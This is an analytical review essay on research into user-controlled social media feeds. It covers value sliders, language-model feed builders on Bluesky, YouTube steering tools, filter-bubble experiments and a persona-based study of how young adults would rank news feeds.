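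In the second experiment, 250 people watched their feed change as they set the sliders themselves. Depending on the person, the limit was one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. They then tried to pick out their own value-ranked feed in four pairs of feeds made from new posts, and succeeded 63.4% of the time. The success rate was 72.6% for people who had changed exactly one slider and 61.5% for those who had changed more than one.

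The decline seems to happen almost entirely at the second slider, with no clear fall after that. However, the comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and the test for a steady decline with each extra slider showed no significant effect.

These success rates overstate how often people recognised their feed, because a guess is right half the time. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart simply guessed, 72.6% correct answers would mean that they truly recognised their feed in about 45% of rounds, and 61.5% would mean about 23%. So extra sliders let people describe what they want in more detail but make it harder to check whether the system has delivered it.

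Recognition is a sensible first test, because it would be odd to claim that people control a feed if they can't tell it from the one they had before. But it is little evidence of whether they like the result. Someone can identify the feed with more humility in it and find it very dull. Participants were asked to identify a feed in a single session, with a small bonus for getting all four rounds right. We don't know whether they would have opened the value-ranked feed again the next day.

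### Do the sliders match people's values?

If people's questionnaire answers closely matched their slider settings, a platform could send out the questionnaire once and use it to work out everyone's weights. For each of the 47 people who had all 19 sliders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues correlated the importance of each value in the questionnaire with the weight on its slider. The correlation was positive for 93.6% of them, but the average was only 0.39. Squaring that average suggests that the questionnaire accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in a typical person's sliders.

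Some of the rest must be noise, but not all of it. The researchers also asked 13 other people to think aloud while they used the sliders. One of them cared about nature but turned its slider down, because discussions of it on X bring out the worst in people. Another turned up achievement to get posts about artificial intelligence. Both choices are reasonable, and nobody could predict them from a survey about what matters in life, so it seems better to ask people about the feed directly.

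The evidence that people's choices follow the conflicts in Schwartz's circle is weaker. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that participants tended to raise neighbouring values together and to avoid raising opposites, but the correlation was only −0.15. Under the paper's definition of distance, a negative correlation would mean the opposite, so either the definition or the sign is presumably wrong.

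### How far the result is from X's own order

The same 47 people produced 188 value-ranked feeds. The average Kendall's tau between these feeds and X's order was 0.06, ranging from −0.57 to 0.67. A tau of 0.06 means the two lists agree on 53% of pairs of posts, compared with an average of 50% for a random order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

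The figure covers only how X ordered the 210 or so posts in each inventory, which it had already picked from everything on the platform. Users' values may have played some part in that selection, which tau does not measure. The study also put the sliders at a disadvantage, because they could only reorder those posts, not bring in better-fitting ones that X had left out. The low tau shows that X's order has little to do with these people's stated values, but not that they would be happier with the value-ranked order, since a random shuffle would also give a tau of about 0. The real agreement may be slightly lower than 0.06, because the rule for ties copies part of X's order into the value-ranked feed. A separate study compares stated values with X's ranking for 715 users.

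Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how strongly each value appeared in X's feed. They added up each value's labels across the top 20 posts, giving higher posts more weight, on a scale that runs to about 42. Hedonism scored highest at 8.9, followed by stimulation at 7.1. Values focused on the self averaged 4.1, and those focused on other people averaged 1.6. When participants set their own weights, self-transcendence rose by 4.5 points and self-enhancement by only 1.3.

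Hedonism and stimulation were also the most common values among all the posts the researchers collected, so the feed may be hedonistic because people write a lot of posts about having fun, rather than because engagement ranking favors those posts. To find out, someone would need to compare the feed with the posts that X did not select.

### A longer list of values

Nineteen values may be too few, or the wrong ones. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) built a library of 78 values. They began with 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a list of values for recommender systems, and studies of what communities on Reddit and Weibo care about. They dropped any value that a reader could not identify from a single post, which left 111, then merged those that usually appeared in the same posts.

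Their tool is a browser extension for X that works much like the sliders. It collects about 70 posts from the For You feed, has a language model label each one 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen, and sorts the posts by the same kind of weighted sum. This takes five to ten seconds. In a check on 12 of the values, the model's labels matched human raters' labels 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present at all.

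Ten of the 12 people who tried both the full library and one of the six shorter lists preferred the library. In a larger experiment, Kolluri and colleagues gave 44 people the full library and 213 people one of the shorter lists, and had them adjust their own feeds for ten minutes. On average, people with the library set weights for about 38 of its values, or 49%. The most popular choices were to see more that was cheerful, useful and wise, and less spam.

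People's answers depended on what else was on the list. Those who had equality on a short list gave it an average weight of 0.50. In the full library, which also offered tolerance, broad-mindedness and compassion, its average weight was 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues take this as a sign that a longer list lets people be more precise, which is plausible. But it also means a platform could make its users appear to care a lot or a little about equality by choosing which values to list beside it.

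Based on the slider experiment, I expect someone who sets 38 values to struggle to tell how any one of them affects the feed.

 

### Describing a feed in ordinary words

Nadia wants to see less abuse of the hostel's residents, unless it announces something that is about to happen. No list, however long, has an entry for that, but she could easily say it in a sentence. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that accepts such sentences on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds for its users. Earlier tools for making custom Bluesky feeds, such as Skyfeed and Graze, expect people to think in keywords, filters and rules.

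Bonsai works in four stages. A language model first turns the user's description into a plan, with suggested sources and criteria for what to include and exclude. The system then fetches posts from those sources, which can be accounts, lists, hashtags, searches or other feeds. A language model scores each post against the criteria. Finally, the system orders the posts by a mixture of relevance, recency and popularity that the user sets. The user can inspect and edit the settings at every stage.

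Bonsai's second stage lets users decide where their posts come from, which is an important difference from the tools for X. The tools built by Jahanbakhsh's and Kolluri's teams could only rearrange posts that X had already chosen.

El Malki and colleagues followed 15 Bluesky users over several weeks. Participants found new material, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts and felt more in control. Building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found a strain. Once they had spelled out what they wanted, they expected the feed to match it closely, and they wanted to see how the system had made its choices. Several of their comments suggested combining a feed they had built with an engagement-ranked one.

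### Asking while people scroll

Compass, the browser extension for YouTube's short videos that prompts people to reflect, reduces the effort by spreading it out. The user starts with a short request, such as "see more" science facts or "avoid" video games, and Compass writes a rough description of what that covers. When it is unclear whether a video fits, Compass asks the user and revises the description. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, Compass suggests a request to avoid gaming clips.

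Barua and colleagues could not change YouTube's ranking algorithm, which learns from behaviour, so Compass generates fake behaviour that matches what people say they want. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the last 48 hours match a "see more" request, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's algorithm responds to this activity as it would to the user's own and recommends more of the same. Compass can also insert videos into the feed directly and remove unwanted ones.

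In the ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without the prompts or the automatic steering. Videos that matched a "see more" request made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it. People with Compass also spent 58.7% of their viewing time on such videos, compared with 21.0% for the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly for the content people wanted to avoid.

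This is better evidence of satisfaction than recognition is, because people watched what they had asked for. But it comes from a very small group. Barua and colleagues recruited through personal connections, mainly sought people aged 18 to 24, and paid each participant $80.

### A public feed with sliders

MySky runs outside the laboratory, as a feed on Bluesky. Its makers include Jonathan Stray, lead author of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a settings panel that exposes each stage of the ranking and a "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel that explains each post's position.

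One group of sliders controls where posts come from. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows settings that give 30% of the weight to accounts the user follows, 20% to posts those accounts liked, 25% to authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% to popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others, so users can't increase them all at once, as they could with the 19 value sliders.

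A second group controls the ranking, which by default gives equal weight to predicted engagement and constructiveness. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that the constructiveness score builds on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. The score rises with signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity and respect, and falls with scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. This would help Nadia more than a tolerance slider, because abuse can lower a post's score instead of merely failing to raise it.

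MySky's users choose how much weight to give constructiveness, as defined by MySky's makers. This gives them less choice than the other tools do. The team plans to add a language model that would let users describe their ideal feed in their own words.

According to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026), the feed had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026. This is far more than any of the experiments reached, and no researcher paid these people to take part. However, the figure counts everyone who uses the feed, whether or not they have moved a slider, and some may just like the default.

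### Will anyone use the controls?

One objection to all these tools is that most people won't bother to use them. The best evidence for it here comes from the comparison group in the Compass study. These seven people were paid to take part, had a one-hour introduction and could edit their requests on a page at any time. Over the ten days they made one refinement between them, and one participant forgot that the system existed. On average, they pressed the button that brought the feed back into line with their requests fewer than twice, although their feeds matched their requests less well than the other group's did.

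Bluesky and related apps already offer thousands of feeds, according to AT Protocol, but few people build their own.

People seem to care what is in their feeds and to be willing to answer questions about them, but they seem unlikely to go looking for the page where they can do so. In the group that got prompts, 73 of the 92 refinements happened inside the feed, where people were already looking. Participants in the Alexandria experiment reordered their feeds nearly seven times in ten minutes when asked to.

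Counting how often people use a control can also understate its importance. Someone might set MySky's sliders once and benefit for a year. Setting them once works less well where the platform keeps learning from clicks, because those clicks can change the feed from what the user asked for.

Low use weakens the argument that sliders give power to users in general. It also makes the chosen settings a biased sample of what users want, since they come from people interested enough to choose.

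### Do people choose narrower feeds?

The other common objection is that people who control their feeds will shut out everyone they disagree with, creating an echo chamber or filter bubble. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this with political news. The study ran in late 2021 with 102 American voters who had passed a short test of political knowledge.

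Each participant read and voted on 30 articles, one at a time, in a session of about an hour. The pool of articles came from 41 news sources, and every article had a political rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Half the participants could only vote articles up or down. The other half also had sliders for how much they wanted to read about each of 11 topics and which political stance they wanted on it. The system showed them these sliders after every five articles, which kept them from forgetting the sliders were there.

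Liu and colleagues compared the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person before and after the session. They measured extremeness as the average distance of the articles' ratings from 0, and diversity as how evenly the articles were spread across the five ratings. Diversity ranges from 0, when all the articles have the same rating, to 1, when each rating has an equal share. Some invented feeds show that the two measures can move in different directions.

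| Feed | Extremeness | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All extreme liberal | 2 | 0 |
| Half extreme liberal, half extreme conservative | 2 | 0.43 |
| Equal shares of all five ratings | 1.2 | 1 |
| All centrist | 0 | 0 |

On average, the news became less extreme for both groups, with extremeness falling by 0.20 among people with sliders and by 0.08 among people who could only vote. Among people with sliders, it fell by about 0.4 for those who started with moderately or highly extreme recommendations, but rose by 0.15 for those who started with the least extreme ones. It fell by 0.12 among people who also started with the least extreme recommendations but could only vote. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a comfortable level of extremeness in between. These differences between the groups are only suggestive, because none passes the stricter statistical threshold the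 researchers calculated to account for testing several hypotheses.

Diversity fell clearly in both groups, by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. The sliders do not seem to be the reason, since a system that learns from votes narrowed the news about as much without them. Narrower feeds alone are therefore not a good reason to prefer learning from people's reactions over giving them control.

Some of the narrowing may occur because the controls limit what people can ask for. The stance slider in this study set an average, so someone who wanted to read both sides on immigration had to choose the same middle setting as someone who wanted only centrist articles. Alexandria has a similar limitation. Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out "diversity of content" because it describes a whole feed and no single post can express it. A tool that scores posts one by one therefore has trouble responding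 to a person who wants variety.

The other studies are only suggestive. Barua and colleagues found no significant difference in the variety of videos with and without Compass, but with 15 people they could easily have missed one. One participant in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' think-aloud sessions liked the value sliders for the opposite of the usual reason, hoping to see the other side's views without the rage-bait that represented them in X's feed.

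Jahanbakhsh and colleagues still take the risk seriously, and they suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, based on how common it is in other people's feeds. Under such a rule, Nadia's neighbours could make tolerance less prominent in their feeds but couldn't remove it entirely.

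## Asking people to rank a feed for an imagined user

Most people never touch the controls, so whoever sets the default decides what their feeds contain and has to imagine the people who will use them. Kim and colleagues asked 20 young Americans to do this by building news feeds for imagined users and explaining their choices. The task is more like asking Nadia about her nephew's feed than about her own, although Nadia has met her nephew and the participants were choosing for people who didn't exist.

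### Where personas come from

Personas come from software design. In *Cooper: The Origin of Personas*, the designer Alan Cooper recalls inventing three characters named Chuck, Cynthia and Rob. Chuck was an analyst who used ready-built templates, Cynthia was an analyst who also wrote them, and Rob was the IT manager who supported them both. Cooper presented his designs from the characters' points of view instead of his own. The programmers saw the sense in the designs because they could identify with the characters.

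A persona makes it harder for designers to attribute their own wishes to "the user". If a team agrees that its persona, Rob, will never write a template, a programmer who would enjoy building a template editor can't easily claim that Rob needs one. *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability* (2024) argues more generally that designers without personas rely too heavily on their own experience and assumptions.

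Cooper meant designers to base personas on real users. Head explains in *Personas* that the names and personal details are fictional, but the designer discovers the persona itself while investigating those users. Even then, it is hard to say whom a persona represents. Each one blends many users, and another team interviewing other people would probably arrive at different personas, according to *Personas as a Powerful Methodology to Design Targeted Professional Development Resources* (2014). *Personagram* (2026) cites research which found that working designers used personas mainly to communicate with each other, and considered them too abstract, impersonal and misleading to design with.

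Personas have long been criticized for inviting stereotypes. A few lines can't fully describe a person, so readers fill in the rest from what they believe about people of that type. Turner and Turner (2011), in *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?*, describe stereotyping as deeply ingrained and hard to avoid, but add that stereotypes of users may be broadly accurate. Stereotyping an office analyst probably does little harm to the design of a reporting tool. Stereotyping is more of a problem when the persona has a political affiliation, because beliefs about what a young conservative reads are often political opinions themselves.

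### One minute of scrolling and ten coins

Before showing anyone a persona, Kim and colleagues compared how people behaved with what they said they wanted. They recruited social media users aged 18 to 24 through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each person had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would, with a timer on the screen. They based the time limit on earlier research in which people viewed about three Facebook posts in 20 seconds.

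Half of the posts came from low-quality sources: an untrustworthy news outlet, a conspiracy page, and a hyper-partisan page from each side. The other half came from a trustworthy outlet, a fact-checker, and two science publications.

Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They had to use all ten coins, so giving a coin to a partisan page left one fewer for science. This forced a trade-off that an ordinary survey question would not, although participants gave up only a share of an imaginary feed.

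People gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but they did not engage with them more. The researchers told people to react instinctively to the mock feed, while the coin task required them to weigh posts against each other, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between quick and careful judgements, not just between words and deeds. The two tasks also used different posts, and so few of them that one gripping conspiracy story in the first set could have made a noticeable difference.

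Kim and colleagues limited the interviews to people who showed a gap, meaning they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin. The researchers interpreted this low allocation as a wish to avoid the category. That interpretation is reasonable if the category includes all the low-quality posts. If it means a single kind, such as conspiracy theories, the test is weak, because ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to only 1.25 each.

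Someone who likes partisan pages and openly wants more of them has no gap, so this screening left the people most likely to defend such a feed out of the interviews. It also means the interviews can't show how common the gap is. Nor can the study show how often young adults consume low-quality content in ordinary life, because participants spent one minute with a feed that the researchers had half filled with it. The University of Maryland's *New Findings on Stated vs Revealed Preferences in Social Media* nevertheless describes the study as demonstrating that young adults frequently consume such content.

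### Building the feed

The 20 interviewees were aged 19 to 24. Each received $40 for a Zoom interview that lasted about an hour and began with a choice of persona.

| Persona | Age | Politics | Habits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Activist | 24 | Liberal Democrat | Often posts about social issues and encourages thoughtful discussion |
| The Free Thinker | 18 | Independent or undecided | Curious but cautious, sometimes shares political news from different sources, open to dialogue |
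| The Young Conservative | 21 | Conservative Republican | Regularly posts about conservative values and discusses how to preserve traditions |

The three personas are described in flattering terms. None of them enjoys celebrity gossip or picks fights with strangers. The Activist is described as encouraging thoughtful discussion and the Free Thinker as reading several sides, so participants who gave them thoughtful, varied feeds were partly following the descriptions.

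Participants first spent about ten minutes describing the persona's ideal feed and the values behind it, while a researcher summarised those values on a shared board. They then took the role of a recommendation system designer and had about 23 minutes to choose and rank posts from an inventory of 15, thinking aloud as they went. They could discard any post but had to explain why.

Everyone worked with the same 15 real Facebook posts, none of which had appeared in the survey. They included posts from both news outlets that score at least 60 out of 100 with the ratings company NewsGuard, such as CNN and Fox News, and lower-scoring ones, such as Breitbart and Daily Kos. Others came from fact-checkers and conspiracy pages, and from educational pages and hyper-partisan ones on both sides. Four randomly chosen posts had tags showing activity in the persona's social circle, such as "Your friend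 liked" or "Student Club reposted".

A Facebook inventory is an awkward choice for people of this age. Digital Content Next's *Gen Z values news but expects clarity and relevance* (2026) reports that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube now play a larger role than Facebook in how young people find news. Sorting text and images on a board gives little idea of what participants would do with a stream of short videos, where it is harder to judge a source before the video starts.

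In the last part of the interview, the researchers placed the participant's own feed beside one that ranked the inventory by each post's total engagement on Facebook, and asked about the differences.

### Less overlap than chance

Kim and colleagues used rank-biased overlap to compare each participant's feed with the engagement-ranked one. As a baseline, they used random feeds with the same average length as the participants' feeds.

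On average, the participants' feeds overlapped less with the engagement-ranked feed than the random feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01). The difference was moderate, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.669). If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, there would be about a 68% chance that a random feed overlapped more with the engagement-ranked feed than a participant's feed did.

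A participant who ignored engagement should land close to the random baseline on average. These participants fell below it because they tended to discard or demote the posts that had drawn the most reactions on Facebook.

Some of that opposition comes from the choice of posts. The posts differed sharply in source quality, so anyone who preferred reliable sources would rank them very differently from an order that put unreliable ones at the top. The same people might have had little to object to if the posts had been recipes and holiday photos. The statistical test doesn't account for this uncertainty. It treats the 20 participants as a sample of possible participants, but all of them faced the same engagement order of the same 15 posts. Another set of posts could have produced a larger difference or none.

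The baseline also differs from a real feed. A platform predicts what a particular user will do, whereas the baseline added up what everyone had done, which favours pages with many followers. One participant complained that the engagement-ranked feed stripped users of their individuality. That is true of the baseline, which would have been the same for the Activist and the Young Conservative, but it is less clearly true of a personalised feed.

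For the same reason, the interview measures a different gap from the survey. The coin task compared what people wanted with what they themselves did, while the interview compared what participants wanted for a persona with what a crowd of strangers had done on Facebook. The participants and the strangers may never have agreed, so a difference between them need not come from a lack of self-control.

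In the slider experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, the orders people produced were nearly unrelated to X's personalised ranking, rather than opposed to it. The two studies differ in too many ways to say whether the persona, the posts or the baseline explains the different results. Still, it would be rash to assume that real feeds are worse than random by their users' own standards.

### Better sources and a similar mix of views

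The participants' feeds put more trustworthy and credible sources near the top than the engagement-ranked feed did. Kim and colleagues measured trustworthiness as the average NewsGuard score of the first $k$ posts, for each value of $k$. The two feeds differed sharply at the top and converged further down. In an invented example, two feeds rank the same four posts, whose sources score 95, 85, 40 and 20. One feed starts with the best source and the other with the worst, so their averages are 95 and 20 at $k=1$, but both are 60 at $k=4$.

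| Posts counted | Average, best source first | Average, worst source first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 73 | 48 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |

If both feeds contain the same posts, their averages must be equal once every post is counted. In a real app the list is practically endless and people read only the start, so the difference at the top is the one that matters.

This is the study's clearest result, but the screening had already made it likely, because only people who gave low-quality news very few coins qualified for an interview. The interviews do show that these people could mostly apply that preference to real posts in a persona's feed, without seeing anyone's quality ratings.

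More surprisingly, the participants' feeds mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement-ranked feed did, even though participants could have discarded every post from one side. Their feeds still leaned left overall. Kim and colleagues see this mix as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers, but they note that 30% of the interviewees were independents, who may be unusually keen on variety. The researchers had also deliberately mixed the politics of the inventory, so a participant who chose posts without looking at the source would have ended up with some variety too.

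Participants still described the engagement-ranked feed as one-sided. One said that it didn't show another side or even an alternative perspective. The measure is based only on the sources' political leanings, so a feed split evenly between Democrats and Republicans insulting each other counts as perfectly balanced. Another participant noticed that a top post involved both parties, and guessed that it was there because they were fighting. These participants seem to think a balanced feed has posts that help a reader to understand an opponent. A platform that optimised the measure could therefore give them a variety of sources without the kind of balance they wanted.

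### Six values and the conflicts between them

Kim and colleagues sorted the reasons participants gave into six values.

| Value | What it means | How participants applied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | Several perspectives instead of one | Placing Fox News and CNN next to each other |
| Accuracy | Credible, factual posts | Moving a fact-checker up because of its reputation |
| Sensitivity | No inflammatory or very negative posts | Discarding a dark story that the persona didn't need to deal with |
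| Information | Something to learn | Discarding posts that add nothing |
| Relevance | Timely or widely discussed topics | Promoting a post that most Americans would agree with |
| Entertainment | Posts that are fun to see | Allowing some light posts alongside the news |

Eleven of the 20 participants mentioned accuracy, nine mentioned information, seven relevance and five entertainment. Most of the discussion was about balance and accuracy.

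These counts don't reliably show which values people thought of unprompted, because the interview guide included an instruction to discuss values "such as relevance, diversity, trustworthiness, educational value". Those examples correspond closely to four of the six values in the table, all but sensitivity and entertainment. The prompts can't fully explain the counts, since only seven people took up relevance, which was on the list. But more people might well have raised entertainment if it had been among the examples, particularly as the researchers had filled the inventory with contrasts between good and bad news sources rather than between dull and funny posts.

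The participants' reasoning when values conflicted is more informative than the counts. They usually put accuracy ahead of entertainment. One participant was happy to mix in some fun as long as the facts came first, and another would not accept people "throwing insults back and forth". A third disliked posts that tell readers they are wrong, but included some when the persona was an independent who might want to see both sides.

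The hardest case was a post that was accurate but likely to set the parties against each other. One participant considered discarding it for stirring up hostility, then hesitated because it was factual. Separate sliders for accuracy and sensitivity would record that both matter to this person, but not how much hostility the person would accept for the sake of a true and important story, information that a ranking formula requires.

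Participants were also more likely to include or promote a post if its tag showed that someone in the persona's circle had liked or shared it. One described putting posts liked by friends or similar groups above "random things". Anspach (2017), in *The New Personal Influence*, argues that social media's features for sharing and endorsing political content make this kind of personal influence easier. The evidence here comes from what participants said while sorting, and four tagged posts are too few to show how far a friend's approval moved a post up the feed.

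The participants in this study seem to have cared about who reacted to a post and why, which a total count of reactions leaves out. They did not reject engagement as such, since a like from a friend is engagement, and so is the popularity that some of them treated as a sign of relevance. A platform could give more weight to reactions from people the user knows, although friends also share low-quality posts.

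### Four feeds that followed engagement

Four participants built feeds that resembled the engagement-ranked one, and they did so for different reasons.

Two people did it on purpose. They were asked to act as the designer of a recommendation system, so they thought about what a company would want. One, who used social media for fun and not for news, said that a company's goal is to keep people on its site for as long as possible. The other looked for unusual posts that would draw the user in.

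Kim and colleagues treat these two as exceptions, but their reading of the instructions was sensible. The task asked participants to serve the persona while playing a designer, and real designers also serve an employer. The other participants apparently resolved this conflict in the persona's favour without comment. Kim and colleagues could easily have avoided the problem by telling everyone that the platform had no need to make money, or by saying that it did and asking them to balance that need against the persona's interests.

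The other two wanted to build educational and trustworthy feeds but didn't know American politics or the news sources well enough, so they chose controversial and attention-grabbing posts by mistake. Their values were much like everyone else's, which an analysis of their feeds alone would have missed. A curated feed isn't a direct statement of someone's values, because it also depends on what the person knows.

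A large field experiment on Facebook suggests that this problem extends well beyond two people. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) gave users a simple interface that prompted them to choose their news pages actively. The prompt alone significantly reduced the political slant of the pages they followed, and the effect persisted. Users chose substantially more reliable pages only when the researchers also gave them information. Most people have some idea of an outlet's politics but may be less sure how carefully it checks its facts.

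Showing quality ratings beside each post in a persona exercise would separate what people value from what they know. Kim and colleagues gave participants that information only at the end. Showing the ratings earlier would also steer participants, because a column of trustworthiness scores strongly suggests that trustworthiness matters. As a compromise, researchers could let participants look up a source when they want to and record how often they do.

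### Is it better to ask about somebody else?

Any method that asks people to choose for a persona has to justify the detour. The case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People give flattering answers about their own feeds.
2. Choosing for someone else removes the reason to do so.
3. People can tell which posts suit the persona.
4. Their choices therefore show how a platform should rank posts.

We have good reason to distrust what people say about their own reading. *Media Measurement Matters*, by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, combines a survey experiment with web-browsing records because self-reported media preferences may differ from the news people actually consume. But people forget what they have read and click on things they would rather not, so a mismatch doesn't prove that they are flattering themselves.

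The coin task asked participants about their own ideal feed, so it offers a rough test of whether the persona made them more candid. Kim and colleagues turned each participant's coins into a ranking of kinds of posts. This ranking was closer to the feed the participant later built for the persona than to the engagement-ranked feed. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that the coins measured real values, which is plausible. The result also gives no sign that the persona led people to reveal less respectable wishes they had been hiding. Either participants were fairly honest about themselves at first, or they gave flattering answers both times.

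Choosing for a persona might even add to the pressure. Participants who put gossip in the feed no longer reveal their own taste for it, but they still show the interviewer what they think is good enough for an 18-year-old. It is also easier to set high standards when someone else has to live with them, and nobody, including the participants, had to read the feeds they built. The participant who kept dark stories away from the persona sounds a little like a parent choosing a film for a child.

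Evidence from software design supports the worry that personas change people's choices as well as reveal them. *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability* reports that personas encouraged developers to give antisocial features lower priority. If a persona makes people more considerate, a researcher can't assume that their answers reflect the views they held before they saw it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may have distanced participants from how they would reason about their own feeds. A study could test this by having the same people build one feed for themselves and another for a persona from the same posts, in random order, with and without an interviewer present. Until someone does this, the experiment by Braghieri and colleagues gives reason to doubt that personas are necessary. Its participants made choices that affected their own Facebook accounts, and they still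 moved towards less slanted news and, when given some information, more reliable news.

It is also unclear how to tell whether a feed suits the persona. Research on real users gives designers some basis for correcting their guesses about someone like Chuck, but they can't consult the Free Thinker, who is imaginary. Participants had a few facts about the persona, and some filled in the rest by drawing on themselves. One said of the persona, "I feel similar." This is unsurprising because participants had picked their own personas. Assigning personas at random would have shown how people choose for someone they don't identify with, as designers of defaults usually have to do.

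Even with a real person to consult, participants often answered two questions at once. One predicted what the persona wanted, discarding a post because the persona might not care about it. Another tried to correct what the persona wanted, insisting on opposing viewpoints so that the persona would not assume their own side could do no wrong. The question about Nadia's nephew can be read in the same two ways, and nobody can tell from the finished feeds how much each reading shaped them.

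A persona is also unrealistically steady. The Free Thinker never comes home tired and wants to look at dogs.

Kim and colleagues use the personas to prompt reflection, so the study does not depend on accurate guesses about anyone. A participant who is wrong about the tastes of an 18-year-old can still have sensible views about what a feed ought to contain. If the guesses can be wrong, though, it is harder to claim that the feeds are more satisfying. Participants did say they were more satisfied with their own feeds than with the engagement-ranked one, but they knew which feed was theirs and had just spent about 20 minutes explaining why it was good. Since an imagined user can't give an opinion, a fairer test would show both feeds, unlabelled, to young people who resemble the persona and see which one they come back to.

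The step from these choices to a rule for platforms is the weakest part of the case. Asking twenty people with similar screening results what they would show one imagined reader doesn't give them the authority to decide what millions of real readers see. The exercise also gave them no reason to think about people outside the feed, such as the target of an insulting post. Participants who chose different personas were designing for different people, so their feeds together aren't a proposal for everyone.

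The interviews can show what kind of rule people want. Participants judged the feed as a whole. The decision to put Fox News and CNN next to each other makes sense only for a list, so a platform would need a final rule for it, like Instagram's limit on successive posts from the same author. One participant proposed a control for how varied the feed should be, which would work the same way. This finding about rules seems more useful than the ranking of six values, and it depends much less on whether participants guessed right about the persona.

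### Letting a language model play the persona

Interviews are slow and expensive, so having a language model play the persona is an appealing alternative. *Personagram* describes a growing body of research on such simulations, including a finding that people consider personas generated by language models engaging and coherent. A persona that answers questions would also fill one of the gaps in the interviews, because a participant who was unsure whether the Free Thinker would care about a post could ask.

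The answers are useful only if they resemble those of real people. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tested this with questions from surveys such as the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. The models received a person's demographic profile and had to answer as that person would. In one version, they reasoned step by step from the profile to an answer. In another, called ClaimSim, they first produced several claims about the question, to make them consider more than one point of view.

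For half of the questions, the claims reflected a single view regardless of the demographic profile. The models also failed to reason over conflicting claims. The lack of variation would be a serious defect in a study of feeds, because if a simulated Activist and a simulated Young Conservative give the same opinion, researchers can't learn how their feeds should differ by comparing them. An explicit party label might separate them more clearly than demographic details do, but possibly by exaggerating their differences, which would again raise the complaint about stereotypes.

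*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds that more detailed persona descriptions do not make language models faithful to individual people. Newer models may do better. Matching the average answer of a large group is also easier than matching one person's, and a platform choosing a default might need only the average.

The most valuable material in the interviews was the participants' reasoning, such as their hesitation over a post that was both accurate and divisive. A model can describe such hesitation convincingly even though no real person felt it. Simulated participants would be better suited to testing the study before researchers pay real ones. A few trial runs might have revealed, for instance, that "designer" can mean someone who works for the user or for the company.

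## When curators project their own politics

A curator who works entirely for the user can still misjudge what that user wants. Suppose Claire, a liberal, is building a feed for the Young Conservative persona. She discards a post from the Daily Caller, which Kim and colleagues class as a hyper-partisan pro-Republican source. The Young Conservative regularly posts about conservative values and might well have enjoyed the post. Claire seems to have built the feed that she would like to read herself.

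If curators do this often, asking people to design feeds for others will mostly reveal the curators' own politics. A platform that recruited more liberals than conservatives would end up with liberal defaults for everyone. But Claire may have discarded the post for other reasons.

### Four reasons to discard the same post

Projection means attributing one's own views or preferences to the person one is choosing for. If Claire is projecting, she finds the site unpleasant and assumes that the persona would too. If she is stereotyping, she relies on beliefs about young conservatives in general, perhaps that they care about church and family and have no interest in quarrels in Washington. She may also not recognise the site and choose to be cautious. Or she may know that the persona would like the post, but think that nobody's feed should contain posts like it.

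| Reason | What Claire thinks | What might change her decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | "He wouldn't want this," because she wouldn't | Learning that people like him do want it |
| Stereotyping | "Conservatives his age don't read this" | Learning what conservatives his age read |
| Ignorance of the source | "I don't know this site" | Information about the site |
| Open judgement | "Nobody should see this" | An argument about what feeds are for |

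If the judgement is an open one, Claire isn't making a mistake about the persona. Her judgement may still be partisan, and one way to check is whether she would discard a post from the Palmer Report, a hyper-partisan pro-Democratic source, when building a feed for the Activist. She could also have several of these reasons at once and be unable to say which one decided it.

Projection doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents* explains that relying on your own mind gives you insight into people who think as you do but misleads you about others. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley cite a 1987 experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming that their partner agreed with them. A 21-year-old Republican might therefore choose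 fairly well for the Young Conservative by projecting.

### What the leftward lean shows

The persona study offers some evidence on whether curators favour their own side. Kim and colleagues scored each post −1 if its source was pro-Democratic, 0 if neutral and +1 if pro-Republican, using classifications from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They measured a feed's slant as the average score of its first $k$ posts. The participants' feeds leaned left, while the engagement-ranked feed generally leaned right. Kim and colleagues write that the participants' leftward lean makes sense given their politics. Eight participants were Democrats, six were independents, four were Republicans and two gave another affiliation.

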